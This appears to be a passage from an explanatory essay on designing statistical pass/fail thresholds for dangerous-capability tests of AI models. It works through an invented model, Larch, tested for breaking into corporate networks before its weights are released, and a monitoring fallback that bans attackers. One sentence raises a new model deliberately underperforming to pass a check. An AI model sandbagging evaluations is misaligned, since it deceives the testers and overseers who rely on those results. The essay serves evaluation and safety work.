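An assessor who suspects that a standard is too strict can try it on two models for which the answer is already reasonably clear. One is an older model that has been widely available for years with no record of contributing to the harm, and the other is known to have the capability. A useful standard clears the older model and fails the capable one. If both fail, a new model's failure is uninformative. If both pass, the standard is too lax or the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability.

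Suppose the older model succeeds in one attempt in 2,000 at each of ten dangerous tasks, and the capable one succeeds in one attempt in ten at one of them. The older model has only a 22 per cent chance of passing a rule that allows no successes in 299 attempts at each task, but a 96 per cent chance of passing one that allows up to two successes in 628 attempts. The capable model has practically no chance of passing either. Both rules give the same protection against a success rate of 1 per cent, so the check shows that the first is needlessly harsh. The unlimited worst-case standard fails every model by design, so it can't pass the check.

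At a hypothetical 100 dollars per attempt, testing the capable model under the second rule costs only about 3,000 dollars, because testers can stop at its third success. Testing the older model costs the full 628,000 dollars, but testers can reuse the result until they change the tasks or tools.

Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra's full abilities could use it as the capable model for hacking. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because dangerous ability is much harder to prove there. Testers could train a model on harmless laboratory tasks and see whether their procedure detects the improvement, but that would test how well they elicit abilities, not whether the threshold is in the right place.

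The check is also limited in hacking, because catastrophes are rare and a clean record is therefore weak evidence that the older model is harmless. If catastrophes happened at random at a steady rate, three years without one would rule out only rates of one or more a year, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that added a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year would still have a 97 per cent chance of a clean record after three years. A defender of the strict rule could therefore argue that failing the older model was right, particularly if better scaffolds have made that model more capable since its release.

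The check also doesn't show where the limit should be. A limit of either 0.2 or 5 per cent would separate success rates of 0.05 and 10 per cent, but the choice could decide whether a new model with a rate between those limits passes. And if the known model performs as well as it can while the new one underperforms on purpose, a successful check may give testers too much confidence.

### One model from start to finish

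Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an invented model called Larch, and has to show that Larch can't break into a corporate network without human help.

The assessor first takes an attacker from the Code: a team of about ten professionals with several months and roughly a million dollars. The team downloads Larch, fine-tunes it and uses it to attack a live network, where the assessor expects defenders to shut the team out after ten tries. The assessor will accept at most a 10 per cent chance that the team gets in. A success rate of 1 per cent per try gives a 9.6 per cent chance over ten tries, so the assessor sets the limit at 1 per cent per try.

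The testers spend 250,000 dollars on fine-tuning. They then try each of six methods 20 times on each of five practice networks, and these 600 attempts cost 60,000 dollars. They decide in advance that Larch fails the final test if it succeeds more than twice in 628 attempts with any one method on any one network. For that test, they try each of the best two methods 628 times on each of five new networks. These 6,280 attempts cost 628,000 dollars, which brings the total to 938,000 dollars, almost as much as the attackers have.

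With this rule, the chance of wrongly passing Larch is at most 5 per cent, and the chance of failing it by bad luck is 23 per cent if its true rate is 0.1 per cent. The company accepts both risks and writes down that, if the claim fails, it will keep the weights private and serve the model through an interface.

An older open-weight model passes the same test, and a model known to be good at hacking fails it within 40 attempts. Larch succeeds six times in total, and at most twice on any one combination. The testers read the six transcripts and find no grading errors or exposed passwords. The claim stands, and the company can publish the weights.

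Suppose the assessor had assumed that the attackers build a copy of the target's network and practise on it in private, so they get 100 tries instead of ten. Larch, the tests and the results are the same.

| | Ten tries | A hundred tries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate that keeps the attackers' chance within 10% | 1.05% | 0.105% |
| Attackers' chance if Larch's rate is 1%, the upper bound for its worst combination | 9.6% | 63.4% |
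| Verdict | Claim stands | Claim fails |

The worst of the ten combinations probably looks bad partly by luck, but pooling the results doesn't support the company's claim either. If all the combinations were equally hard, six successes in 6,280 attempts would give an upper bound of about 0.19 per cent, and the attackers would still have up to a 17 per cent chance of succeeding. More testing probably wouldn't help. The smallest test that could support the lower limit requires 2,844 attempts without a success at each combination and would cost 2.8 million dollars in total. If Larch's true rate is about 0.1 per cent, as the results suggest, it has only a 6 per cent chance of getting through one combination with no successes. Larch may be just inside the limit, but the company has no practical way to show it.

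The company therefore turns to its fallback, and has to show that its monitoring keeps customers from making too many tries. Suppose that reviewers detect and ban an attacker after one failed try in ten. Even if Larch succeeded 1 per cent of the time without any fine-tuning, the attacker's chance of getting in before a ban would be

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99\times 0.9}\approx 0.092$$

That is within the 10 per cent limit, so the same test results that no longer justify publishing Larch could justify offering it as a service. The company would also have to show that banned attackers can't return under new names and that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could make all 100 tries in private.
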